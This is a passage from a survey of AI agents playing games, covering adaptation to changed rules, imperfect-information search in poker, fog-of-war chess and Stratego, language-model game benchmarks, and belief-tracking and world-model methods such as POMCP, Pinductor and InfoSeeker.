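| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
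| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

On average, the seven models improved about a third more slowly when a game's surface details changed than when the game stayed the same. Some slowdown is expected, because an agent that replays an identical game can repeat its best moves without understanding them. The size of the slowdown shows how much an agent relied on this repetition. Some agents, for example, kept choosing the same menu position after the dishes had moved. In an office game, Claude Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch.

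The harness mattered here too. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol learned slightly faster when the surface changed than when it didn't. In both cases, it learned more slowly than it had in OpenCode with nothing changing.

### What if a discovered rule stopped working?

Agents in these games meet new mechanics and surroundings, but a rule they have learned correctly stays true. A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that an agent can discover rules in few actions, extend them at the next level and plan with them. An agent needs the same abilities after an unannounced change, once it has noticed the change.

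The games make this realisation unusually easy because they are deterministic. A single frame that contradicts the agent's prediction proves that its account of the game is wrong or incomplete, whereas an agent with an unreliable tool can't conclude that from a single failure. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 also has little reason to doubt a rule that has worked throughout a level, so the games don't show whether it would keep checking it.

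Scores on the two kinds of test don't match well so far. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than GPT-6 Sol on AdaExploreBench. On ARC-AGI-3, however, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35.00%, while GPT-6 Sol's successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 96.37%. The harnesses differed, so this is only weak evidence that the two tests measure different abilities.

Researchers could easily test how well an agent adapts to a rule change, because ARC Prize publishes instructions for editing the public games. They could change what one key does after 30 moves, leave everything else alone, and count how many more actions the agent needs than in the unedited game. The program that Astra wrote for tu93 compared predictions with observations, so it would probably detect such a change within a move or two, provided the agent kept running it after the rules seemed settled.

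## Games with hidden information and open-ended games

The ARC-AGI-3 games have no opponent, but in poker another player holds the missing information and can gain by misleading the agent. Researchers have built programs, each for a single game, that beat the best human players at poker, Stratego and fog-of-war chess. General language models are usually weaker against a skilled opponent, but they can finish video games that take people about 25 hours.

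### Why guessing the hidden card fails

A chess program looks ahead by trying moves and replies from the position on the board. When some cards are hidden, one flawed shortcut is to guess them, search as if everybody could see them, repeat this for many guesses, and choose the move with the best average result. A very small card game shows the flaw.

Anna and Ben each put one chip in the pot. Ben holds a king, and both players know it. Anna draws an ace or a queen with equal probability, and only she sees which. She can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet another chip. If she bets, Ben can fold and lose his first chip, or call by adding a second chip. If he calls, the higher card wins.

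If Anna has the queen and searches as if the cards were face up, she assumes Ben will see it and call. Betting would then lose two chips and checking only one, so she never bluffs. If Ben assumes Anna is equally likely to have either card, calling averages 0 chips, because he loses two to an ace and wins two from a queen. Folding loses one, so he always calls. But if Anna never bluffs, she bets only with an ace, and he loses two chips every time he calls. If he notices this and always folds instead, Anna can bet with either card and win a chip every hand.

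The table gives Anna's average winnings per hand, in chips.

| | Ben always folds | Ben always calls | Ben calls two-thirds of bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna bets only with the ace | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Anna also bets a third of her queens | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Anna always bets | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

If Anna bets with every ace and a third of her queens, she averages a third of a chip whatever Ben does. If Ben calls two-thirds of her bets, he loses no more than that on average whatever Anna does. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

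A search that treats all cards as face up never finds the bluff, because a bluff only works if Ben can't see Anna's card. Anna's right play with a queen also depends on what she would have done with an ace. If she never bet her aces, Ben would know that every bet was a bluff.

### Searching over everything the players might hold

A sound search has to plan for both of Anna's possible cards, even when she knows she has the queen. It starts from what both players know, that she is equally likely to have either card, and works out a complete strategy for each player.

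One common method, counterfactual regret minimization, gradually improves both players' strategies. After each round, it calculates how much better each action would have done than the current strategy, and raises the probability of the actions that would have done better. If Anna bluffs with half her queens, for example, calling loses Ben 0.67 chips on average and folding loses 1, so he calls more often. Once he calls more than two-thirds of the time, bluffing loses Anna more than checking, so she bluffs less. Averaged over all rounds, Anna's strategy settles at bluffing with one-third of her queens, and Ben's at calling two-thirds of the time.

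In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, so there are about 1.6 million possible combinations of the two hands, which a computer can easily store. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) credit search over all such combinations with the breakthroughs in no-limit poker. Libratus beat top professionals at the two-player game in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019. Pluribus also needed shortcuts that work only in poker.

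*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports that a newer poker program, GTO Wizard AI, beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

### Fog-of-war chess

In fog-of-war chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. A player often can't tell which of a million positions is the real one. The opponent is also unsure and has to consider positions that the first player has already ruled out. Accounting for what each player thinks the other might think can mean considering 10¹⁸ positions, far too many for the search used in poker.

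Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, works with a small sample instead:

1. It keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen, and draws at most a few hundred at random.
2. It builds a tree of possible moves from these positions and its earlier calculations. It leaves out any position if it knows that the opponent knows that it has ruled that position out.
3. It computes an approximate equilibrium for this tree, extends the tree along promising moves, and repeats this until its time is up.
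4. It chooses among at most three of the most probable moves.

Obscuro evaluates positions at the ends of its search tree with Stockfish 14, an ordinary chess program that sees every piece. It therefore still uses the shortcut of treating every piece as face-up there, where this apparently does less harm. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that leaving out positions isn't always correct in theory either.

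Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength and beat the top-ranked player on chess.com 16 games to 4. It ran on consumer hardware. Each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move, which favours a computer, but most people play the game at about this speed.

Obscuro played better with more thinking time, but with diminishing returns. Between a sixteenth of a second and half a second per move, a version with twice as much time scored about 56% against the faster one. Between two and sixteen seconds, it scored only about 52%. If these gains add up, a version that thinks 256 times as long as the fastest would score about 80% against it.

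Both the search algorithm and the time mattered. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish with a crude formula that counts pieces and visible squares, the program still scored 55% against the previous best program. Limiting the randomness of its moves also helped, although some randomness is necessary in theory. The normal version scored 70% against one that could choose among more moves.

### Stratego

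Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of over 10³³ possible ways, and a piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights.

DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego by playing against itself, without search, and reached a high ranking on a Stratego website in 2022. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that its opponents on the site were well below the top level. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who played it beat it.

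The Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games against four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Its developers estimate that training it cost less than $8,000, compared with $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

Ataraxos also learned by playing against itself, but it searches before each move. One neural network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. The program draws many such guesses and plays each candidate move forward up to 40 moves, with a second network choosing for both sides. It then shifts the second network's move probabilities slightly towards the moves that did well. Each simulation starts from a guess, as in the shortcut that failed in the card game, but the simulated players choose their moves without seeing each other's hidden pieces. Because of this, and because the shift is small, the program keeps most of the bluffing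 it learned in training.

Sokota and colleagues also tested the program with search switched off or altered. On the Elo rating scale, a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2095 | 0.004 |
| Full search | 2218 | 1.26 |
| Search that guesses pieces as if the opponent had played at random | 2148 | 1.07 |
| Search that ignores the network's usual choices | 1733 | 1.26 |

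The full search has an expected score of about 67% against the version without search. More than half of this gain disappears when the guesses about hidden pieces are poor. More surprisingly, the search in the last row makes the program much worse than no search at all. Sokota and colleagues explain that this search exploits quirks of the simulated opponent that real opponents don't share.

AI agents can sometimes reach superhuman play without search. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play a fast war game with a mostly hidden map. After seven days of self-play on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

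### Adapting opponents and changing rules

To an agent, an opponent's change of strategy looks like a change in the rules, because the same move now leads to different results. But in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent doesn't have to notice the change. In the middle row of the card game table, Anna averages a third of a chip however Ben changes his play.

The Stratego match tested this. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him and had three weeks to look for a weakness he could use repeatedly, but he won only one game.

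The equilibrium strategy is safe, but it can win less than a strategy that exploits an opponent's mistakes. If Ben always folds, Anna could win a whole chip per hand by always betting, but the equilibrium strategy earns her only a third of a chip. The guarantee also doesn't extend to games with more than two players or with shared interests, such as negotiations.

The guarantee also fails if the actual rules change. Suppose the deck is secretly altered so that Anna draws the ace only a quarter of the time. If she keeps bluffing with a third of her queens, she loses half a chip per hand to a Ben who always calls. If she bluffed at the correct rate for the new deck, one queen in nine, she would lose only a third of a chip per hand. None of the matches above tested this kind of change, because the programs knew the exact rules and those rules stayed the same.

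### What the simulator provides

These programs show that excellent play is possible even with an enormous number of hidden possibilities. Planning with hidden state is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, but Obscuro plays better than any known person by sampling a few hundred of as many as a million possible positions.

They achieve this with an exact simulator of the game. Ataraxos trained on 208 billion simulated moves. An agent practising on a real website at one action per second would need about 6,600 years to take that many actions. A simulator also lets a program return to the current position and try something else, whereas an office agent can't take back an email and try a different one.

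An agent could search with an approximate simulator instead, for example by having a language model predict how a customer will react. The 1733 rating in the Stratego table shows the risk of that approach. In that test, the rules were exact and only the simulated opponent was unrealistic, yet relying too heavily on the simulation produced worse play than not searching. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

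An agent's skill at one game doesn't automatically transfer to another. Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to beat the previous best programs at the card games Hanabi and dou dizhu, but they trained new networks for each game.

### Language models against opponents

A language model can play poker using what it has read about the game, without practising against itself. *PokerSkill* (2026) makes the strong claim that models can play at expert level this way, without extra training or an equilibrium-finding program. In its experiments, models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI.

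The tests need so many hands because luck dominates short matches. They also use a method called AIVAT, which estimates how much of each result came from luck and subtracts it. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* reports that AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten, and *PokerSkill* reports a factor of about thirty. GPT-5.5 costs about $0.30 per hand at its highest reasoning setting, or about $1,500 for 5,000 hands, which is a substantial fraction of the cost of training Ataraxos.

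A tournament between language models, such as the one Google announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), ranks the models but doesn't show how far they are from the best poker programs.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) had language models play card games with newly written rulebooks, so memorised strategies would be of little use. It also had other models rate the players' written reasoning. In games with a lot of private information, players who reasoned more about that information won by more. In games that reward looking ahead, players who reasoned more about future play won by more. Reasoning about the opponent made no detectable difference.

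One explanation is that the models' ideas about their opponents were often wrong. Another is that a sound strategy doesn't need such ideas, as in Anna's case. The findings are correlations, so they can't settle the question.

Strong results against fixed opponents can also hide a lack of variety. *TextCraft* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won 96 of 100 games of a text-based strategy game in which players build armies. It opened at least 97 of those games the same way, with an army made up mostly of one unit, the marauder. All four of its losses began with that opening too. Most attempts to counter the opening failed, so Astra could keep winning without changing it. Its record therefore doesn't show how well it would adapt to an opponent that had studied its games and found a reliable counter.

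In 2025, specialised programs were still clearly better than language models at Pokémon battles, in which each player chooses a team in secret and reveals it as the battle goes on. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with more than 100 entrant teams, in which programs built on self-play or search dominated those built on language models. The best specialised programs were competitive with top human players, but not superhuman.

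Players of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, need language because they negotiate in private before they all move at once. A program that reached human level in 2022 combined a language model with a separate component for strategic planning.

### Finishing Pokémon

The single-player Pokémon games test how well an agent explores a large map, trains a team and solves puzzles, without a clever opponent. Each early run used its own harness, and the developers counted progress differently.

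| Model | Game | Length of the completed run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after changes to the harness | Blue | 406 hours |
| o3 | Red | 18,184 steps |
| GPT-5 | Red | 6,470 steps |

The first figure comes from GamesRadar's *Google AI is worse at Pokemon than I was*, and the steps come from TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. The two Gemini runs used the same model, so they show how much a harness can matter.

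Claude's developers gave it less help, and it took much longer to finish. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how three versions played Pokémon Red. Claude Opus 4.5 spent over 50,000 steps in one office building because it ignored the key card on the floor, and another 112,000 in a mansion whose switches it couldn't keep track of. Claude Opus 4.6 needed only about 30,000 steps to reach Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game, but then stayed there for months. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026.

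To get through Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. According to the account, Opus 4.6 failed because of poor vision. A commenter who followed the runs disagrees, recalling that the model sometimes noticed the switch but misidentified it as an item or a decoration. At one point it wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but it then deleted the note while cleaning up its memory. If the commenter is right, the information was on the screen and briefly in the agent's notes, and the agent failed partly because it did not retain what it had learned.

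The developer also changed the harness for Opus 4.7, letting the model zoom in, save screenshots and press more buttons in one step. The model could see the switches without zooming in, so the zoom tool probably wasn't decisive, but the extra button presses make its step count hard to compare with earlier counts. Claude Fable 5 later finished a remake, Pokémon FireRed, from screenshots alone.

Karten and colleagues timed five models up to the first major opponent in Pokémon Emerald. All five ran in the same harness, which makes it easier to separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

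| Player | Time |
|---|---|
| Fastest human | 18 minutes |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | About 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

The harness included a route-finding program and separate helper agents for battles and puzzles. None of the leading models of the time made meaningful progress without a sophisticated harness. *Orak* (2025) also gave every model the same setup and found large differences between models in Pokémon Red. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 and GPT-4o scored 38.9, while eight of the twelve models scored zero.

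### Games that punish mistakes

In Pokémon, a player who loses a battle returns to a safe place and can try again, so an agent that keeps trying will eventually find the way forward by chance.

NetHack is much harsher, since the player explores a new dungeon in each game and death ends the attempt. Many facts are hidden even from someone who knows all the rules. For example, the game shuffles potion colours, so a colour that meant healing in one game may be harmful in the next. A careful player tests unknown items when a bad result would do little damage, much like the agent that listens before opening a door in the tiger problem.

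*BALROG* (2024) tested language models on six games, of which NetHack was the hardest. Hardly any agent gets near the end of NetHack, so *BALROG* measures partial progress on a scale derived from gameplay data. All the models in that first round, which are now two years old, were very far from solving NetHack, and they generally did worse when they also received images. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, each model plays each task 5 to 25 times, so small differences between models mean little.

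More recent evidence comes from Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player fights a series of battles and starts again after dying. The player doesn't know which cards will come next or what lies further along the route. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that leading models could barely win a few months earlier, but now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting. At the hardest setting, the best win rate is 20%. Current models can therefore cope with permanent death, but they still struggle when the game leaves little room for error.

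### Practice on an obscure game

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested three leading models on Earthborne Rangers, a card-based adventure game that few people have written about. Each model played the opening part 30 times. The models had the rulebook and a card database, and could take notes between attempts. Only the last fifth of the attempts counted, so the models could use the earlier ones to experiment.

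The three models' scores didn't improve. An experienced human player achieved 20 of the 21 objectives, far more than any of the models. The models probably did better on their first attempt than most beginners would, so they understood the rules reasonably well.

The models lost mainly because they took too much "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. The expert lost about 0.6 cards per round this way, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, and random play lost 3.5. The models pursued objectives before dealing with the creatures and obstacles that caused the fatigue.

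The models also experimented too little. Players can build 32 broad types of deck, and the best may be worth twice as many points as the worst. Yet even in the attempts that didn't count, each model used a single type at least half the time. When Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide, they gained 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

Agents did improve with practice in the text games of Li, Qiu and colleagues, but those games had hidden rules to discover and write down. In Earthborne Rangers, the rules are in the rulebook, and the agent has to learn judgement from results that also depend heavily on the shuffle. A single good or bad attempt is therefore weak evidence of how good the deck is. The models Epoch AI tested also predate GPT-6 Astra, and nearly all the tests used a simple harness. A few trials with Claude Code and Codex gave no significant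 improvement.

### Familiar games with something changed

Chess, poker and Pokémon all have published rules, and models are trained on a great deal of text about them. Researchers can test how much this helps by changing the game.

In *The Brave Wanderer*, a blog post, Claude Fable 5 plays Pokémon FireRed and then Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made version from January 2026 with a new story and largely unfamiliar places. The model had the same harness and 2,000 turns in each game.

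| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Time taken | 6 hours 45 minutes | 8 hours 43 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated screens | 8% | 11% |

The model was two to three times slower than a person in FireRed and about nine to thirteen times slower in the unfamiliar version. It mostly had trouble finding its way. It walked past a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, and hours later noted a task there. At the end of the run, it was still guessing where the building was.

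The model coped better with a changed rule. In this version of the game, a Pokémon called Sentret can learn the move Surf, which it can't do in the official games, and the model taught it the move without difficulty. This is only one small example, and the game offered the option, so the model didn't have to infer the new rule from failures.

The comparison uses one run of each game. Some of the difference comes from the map, because the fan-made version begins with a more confusing maze. For a better test, the author proposes rearranging the map of the official game so that memorised routes mislead the model.

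*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) keeps the rules of chess fixed and varies how familiar the positions are. It measures how much worse each move is than the best one. Across several generations of GPT models up to GPT-5, this loss was 4.75 times as large in moderately familiar positions as in very familiar ones, and 7.79 times as large in the least familiar. Outside very familiar positions, the models struggled to do consistently better than a player who picks legal moves at random. The pattern remained after correcting for how difficult the positions were. Chess has no hidden information, so this weakness is related to unfamiliarity rather than partial observability.

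*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and changes how the pieces move. The model has to work out the rule for each of eight kinds of piece, one of which might move exactly two squares diagonally. Reasoning before answering sometimes made models worse at this. The near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores of late 2026 suggest that the finding doesn't hold for the strongest current models, at least when they can test their ideas by acting.

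Newly released games are another natural test, because a model can't have read guides to them. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) used the sequel for this reason soon after its release in March 2026. The sequel keeps the basic structure of the original game but adds characters, cards and mechanics, so knowledge of the original is partly useful and partly misleading.

All these altered games use the new rules or maps from the first move, so none tests whether an agent notices a change during play.

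## Experiments that add beliefs, world models, search or training

Language agents often act before they have enough evidence, lose track of what they have learned, or keep relying on a rule that has stopped working. Researchers have tried to fix these problems by adding software that tracks the agent's beliefs, a simulator to search, instructions to test assumptions first, or extra training. Most of these additions raise scores, but several fail when their model of the rules is wrong.

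### Planning by simulation

Later systems borrow much of their machinery from POMCP (partially observable Monte-Carlo planning), an algorithm that Silver and Veness introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* in 2010. It needs a simulator, which is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem has heard the tiger once on the left:

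1. POMCP stores its belief as a collection of possible states, called particles. Out of 1,000 particles, about 850 have the tiger on the left. It picks one at random and treats it as the truth for one simulation.
2. It simulates a series of actions from that state, such as listening again and then opening the right-hand door, and adds up the rewards.
3. It repeats this thousands of times and keeps an average for each action after each history of actions and observations.
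4. It takes the action with the highest average in the real world.
5. It then runs the same action on randomly chosen particles, and keeps a resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one.

If the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left again, the last step keeps 85% of the particles with the tiger on the left but only 15% of the others. About 97% of those kept have the tiger on the left, which matches Bayes' rule.

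During the simulations, POMCP has to balance actions that look good against actions it has hardly tried. After a history h that it has already explored, it picks the action a with the highest value of

V(ha) + c × √(ln N(h) ÷ N(ha))

where V(ha) is the average reward after that action, N(h) and N(ha) count the simulations that reached h and then chose a, and c is a constant. The second term is large for rarely tried actions. In unexplored territory, it picks actions at random or by a simple rule.

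POMCP's averages depend on what the agent has seen, not on the state drawn in the first step. If the search treated the drawn state as visible, it would open the right door every time, and listening would appear useless. POMCP avoids this flaw, which is the same one that comes from guessing the hidden card.

Silver and Veness proved that the search approaches the best plan as the number of simulations grows, provided the belief is correct. On a partly hidden version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, POMCP averaged 260 points without any knowledge of the game, while simulation without step 3's record of histories averaged 130. In Battleship, the record helped only a little.

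### Keeping the belief outside the model

Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine computes the exact belief but does no search. It shows GPT-4o the probabilities instead of the record of past actions and sounds. This improved GPT-4o's results in the tiger problem, but episodes averaged 1,270 tokens, compared with 459 for the version with no memory, mostly because the agent listened before opening a door.

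The gain is uncertain. When Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the same setup for their ablations (tests that remove one component at a time), its success rate fell from 95% to 84%, and it lost 9.2 points on average, close to the 12 points that the other versions had lost. Opening a single wrong door loses so many points that averages over 25 or 40 episodes vary widely.

GPT-4o also didn't make full use of the belief. The best plan is to listen at least twice before opening a door, but the agent listened only 1.45 times on average, so it must have opened a door too early in at least 11 of the 40 episodes. Even when given a belief of 0.85, it opened a door at an expected reward of −6.5. Part of its weakness was therefore in choosing actions, rather than in tracking probabilities.

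The ablations show that the agent relied on the engine. Without the correction step, the belief stayed at 0.5, and in 23 of 25 episodes the agent was still listening when time ran out. Removing the prediction step made no clear difference, as expected, because listening doesn't move the tiger.

On a larger problem, a simulated network of six machines that may or may not be vulnerable, the engine did not clearly help. GPT-4o averaged −2.8 points with the engine, 7.9 with its own written notes and −5.4 with no memory, but the uncertainty was much larger than these differences. The version with the engine also used 38% more tokens than the one with no memory. Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only two of the six comparisons they had planned. They left out POMCP, an ordinary planner that could use the same description of the problem, so it is unclear whether a language model adds anything here.

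Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, let the agent decide when to consult the belief. In a simulated home, it can ask where the mug is and receive a ranked list of places. If five cupboards are equally likely and the first turns out to be empty, the probability of each of the others rises from 20% to 25%. They argue that agents need a belief as well as the ability to simulate the future, because a driver who imagines changing lanes may imagine only the cases in which the blind spot is empty. A belief would show that the blind spot is unknown, which is a reason to look. Agents with access to the belief performed better overall in the household, science and grid-world tasks, but the researchers built each belief system by hand for its test.

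### A language model that writes the simulator

POMCP and the Belief-State Engine both need somebody to supply the rules. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinductor, which uses a language model to write those rules as a program. The model reads a description of the task, a list of the kinds of things a state can contain, and a few recorded episodes. It writes code for the starting states, the effects of actions, the observations and the rewards.

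Pinductor never has access to the true state. It scores a draft program by running a set of particles through it, using the recorded actions, and measuring how closely the predicted observations match the recorded ones. The language model receives the worst mismatches and revises its code. A planner then uses the best program to choose actions, and Pinductor revises the program again as new episodes come in.

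Six and colleagues compared it with POMDP Coder, a similar method that sees the true states while it learns. Both methods used Qwen 3.6 Plus. The table shows the share of 30 episodes each method won. The first five tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds where the agent sees only a 3-by-3 area. In Blocks World, the agent must stack six blocks but sees only one of three columns at a time.

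| | Pinductor | POMDP Coder | Correct rules, same planner | Qwen 3.6 Plus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Goal in a random corner | 83% | 80% | 93% | 23% |
| Lava | 83% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Locked door | 53% | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Four rooms | 80% | 60% | 80% | 10% |
| Blocks World | 60% | 100% | 97% | 50% |
| Minesweeper, easy | 67% | 67% | 60% | 67% |
| Minesweeper, medium | 0% | 0% | 3% | 13% |
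| Minesweeper, hard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On MiniGrid, Pinductor and POMDP Coder both won about 80% on average, so not seeing the true state made little difference. Qwen 3.6 Plus won only 28% when it chose the moves itself. In Minesweeper, however, Qwen did at least as well alone as with Pinductor. Even the correct rules helped little on the larger boards, because the planner tracked only 80 particles for 1.9 million or more possible layouts and looked only one or two steps ahead.

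Most of the gain on MiniGrid came from revising the program. With a single unrevised draft, the win rate was 8% in the lava world and 5% in the four rooms. Removing the description also cut the average reward in the lava world from 0.59 to zero. Pinductor needs little practice. It played three episodes in each world, and its results were broadly comparable to those of DreamerV3, a conventional learning system that started from the same recordings and played 1,000 episodes.

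In Blocks World, a single wrong rule accounts for almost the whole gap. The recorded episodes never show what happens when the gripper is told to move past the last column. It stays where it is, but some of the programs wrongly had it reappear at the other end. Agents with a fully correct program won 95% of their episodes, and agents with this error won none.

The agents with the wrong rule had evidence against it, because 38% of their actions changed nothing, compared with 6% for the others. Yet two of the ten runs kept the wrong rule throughout. Three more started with a correct program but introduced the wrong rule in later revisions, and only one of those three recovered.

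Some errors in a world model don't affect planning. In half of the lava runs, the final program wrongly treated lava as impassable instead of deadly, but the planner avoided it either way. An incorrect rule hurts planning when it makes a bad action look best, so how accurately a world model predicts isn't a reliable guide to how well an agent will plan with it.

### Testing assumptions before planning

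*Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* presents InfoSeeker, a simpler method that uses prompting alone, without a simulator or calculated belief. The model is prompted to run a few diagnostic trials and summarise the results before writing a plan. If the plan fails, the cycle starts again. To diagnose reversed controls, for example, a robot can try all four directions and note where each one takes it.

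The tests included ordinary tasks and altered versions, in which a robot arm was miscalibrated, controls were reversed or paint tubes had the wrong labels. The table shows success rates on the altered versions within 100 steps, including diagnostic trials. "Best other" is the best result among four existing methods on each task. These methods include ReAct, in which the model alternates short reasoning with single actions, and planners that revise their plans after failures.

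| | Gemini 2.0 Flash, best other | Gemini 2.0 Flash, InfoSeeker | GPT-4o, best other | GPT-4o, InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated arm | 6% | 80% | 12% | 22% |
| Reversed controls | 18% | 46% | 8% | 44% |
| Contaminated paint | 60% | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Wrong paint labels | 6% | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| One stack, unknown inventory | 22% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
| Several stacks, unknown inventory | 36% | 34% | 50% | 26% |

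The paper's headline gain of 74 percentage points is for Gemini 2.0 Flash with the miscalibrated arm. Averaged over all six tasks, the gain over the best other method was 28 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o did much worse with InfoSeeker on the hardest stacking task. The most common cause of failure in the stacking tasks was drawing the wrong conclusion from the trials.

Ablations on the single-stack task suggest that the trials matter most. A plain planner reached 42% after 310 steps, and adding trials raised this to 82%. With both trials and summaries, the agent reached 72% in only 135 steps. The trials also saved time. With one minute per attempt, InfoSeeker succeeded in 98% of cases and the next-best method in 62%.

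Telling agents that they might have misunderstood the environment raised the other methods' success rates by at most 12 points. Ye's instruction to office agents helped GPT-5.5 far more, but that instruction spelled out a strategy and GPT-5.5 is a newer model, so either could explain the difference.

InfoSeeker doesn't decide whether a trial is worth running. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) addresses this by giving GPT-4o mini a limited number of checks, each using one step, and comparing ways to choose which belief to check. The alternatives include checking at random and at regular intervals.

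### Lessons from experience and training

An agent may also improve by practising. *EvoEmpirBench* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests this with two games. In one, the agent moves through a 9-by-9 maze with coins, tools and moving monsters, and sees only the area near it. In the other, it removes groups of matching blocks while new blocks fall from the top. The situation changes constantly in both games, but the rules stay the same.

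The method adds lessons to the model's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. After each game, the model writes a lesson and replays the game with it. It keeps the lesson if it wins with a higher score than before. Scores vary by chance, so a useless lesson can pass this test. But the system also undoes its latest additions if average results get worse. The table shows success rates over 90 games, before and after using this method.

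| | Maze | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% → 54% | 33% → 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% → 64% | 38% → 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69% → 72% | 41% → 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% → 79% | 40% → 53% |
| People | 90% | 87% |

Each figure comes from 90 games, so only Gemini 2.5 Flash's improvement in the maze is clearly larger than chance would usually produce. Showing GPT-4.1 the whole maze helped it more than the lessons did, raising its success rate to 93%. Lessons can also lower success at first. In one series of maze games, the success rate fell from 67% to 57% before rising to 77%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to hasty generalizations, such as concluding from one lucky game that bold exploration works.

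Reinforcement learning, which does change the weights, usually rewards each attempt separately, and this discourages exploration. Suppose an agent has three attempts at a game, and testing an unknown switch loses the first but shows how to win the other two. Rewarding each attempt separately discourages the test, while rewarding the total over all three encourages it.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains agents in the second way and has them reflect on each attempt before the next. This improved performance over ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% in a simulated web store. The agents also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks. *MAGE* (2026) applies the idea to games against a varied population of opponents. This is closer to training for changing rules, since whether a move works can depend on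 the opponent.

For STT-Arena, Hui and colleagues trained a small model directly on events that disrupt a plan midway, but they tested it only on tasks of the same kind.

### When the added component is out of date

A component that stores rules can make the same mistake as the tiger agent with the broken sensor. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if the model is wrong, and that handling changing rules would require either a model of possible changes or a way to forget old evidence.

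| Method | Where its rules come from | What it does after an unannounced change |
|---|---|---|
| POMCP | A supplied simulator | Keeps using the old rules, and may run out of particles if observations no longer fit |
| Belief-State Engine | A supplied model | Keeps using the old rules, but flags observations they make impossible |
| Pinductor | Code written from recorded episodes | Revises the code, but still scores it on old episodes |
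| InfoSeeker | Its latest trials | Runs new trials once a plan has failed |
| Zhao and colleagues' lessons | Earlier games | Tests new lessons, but not old ones |

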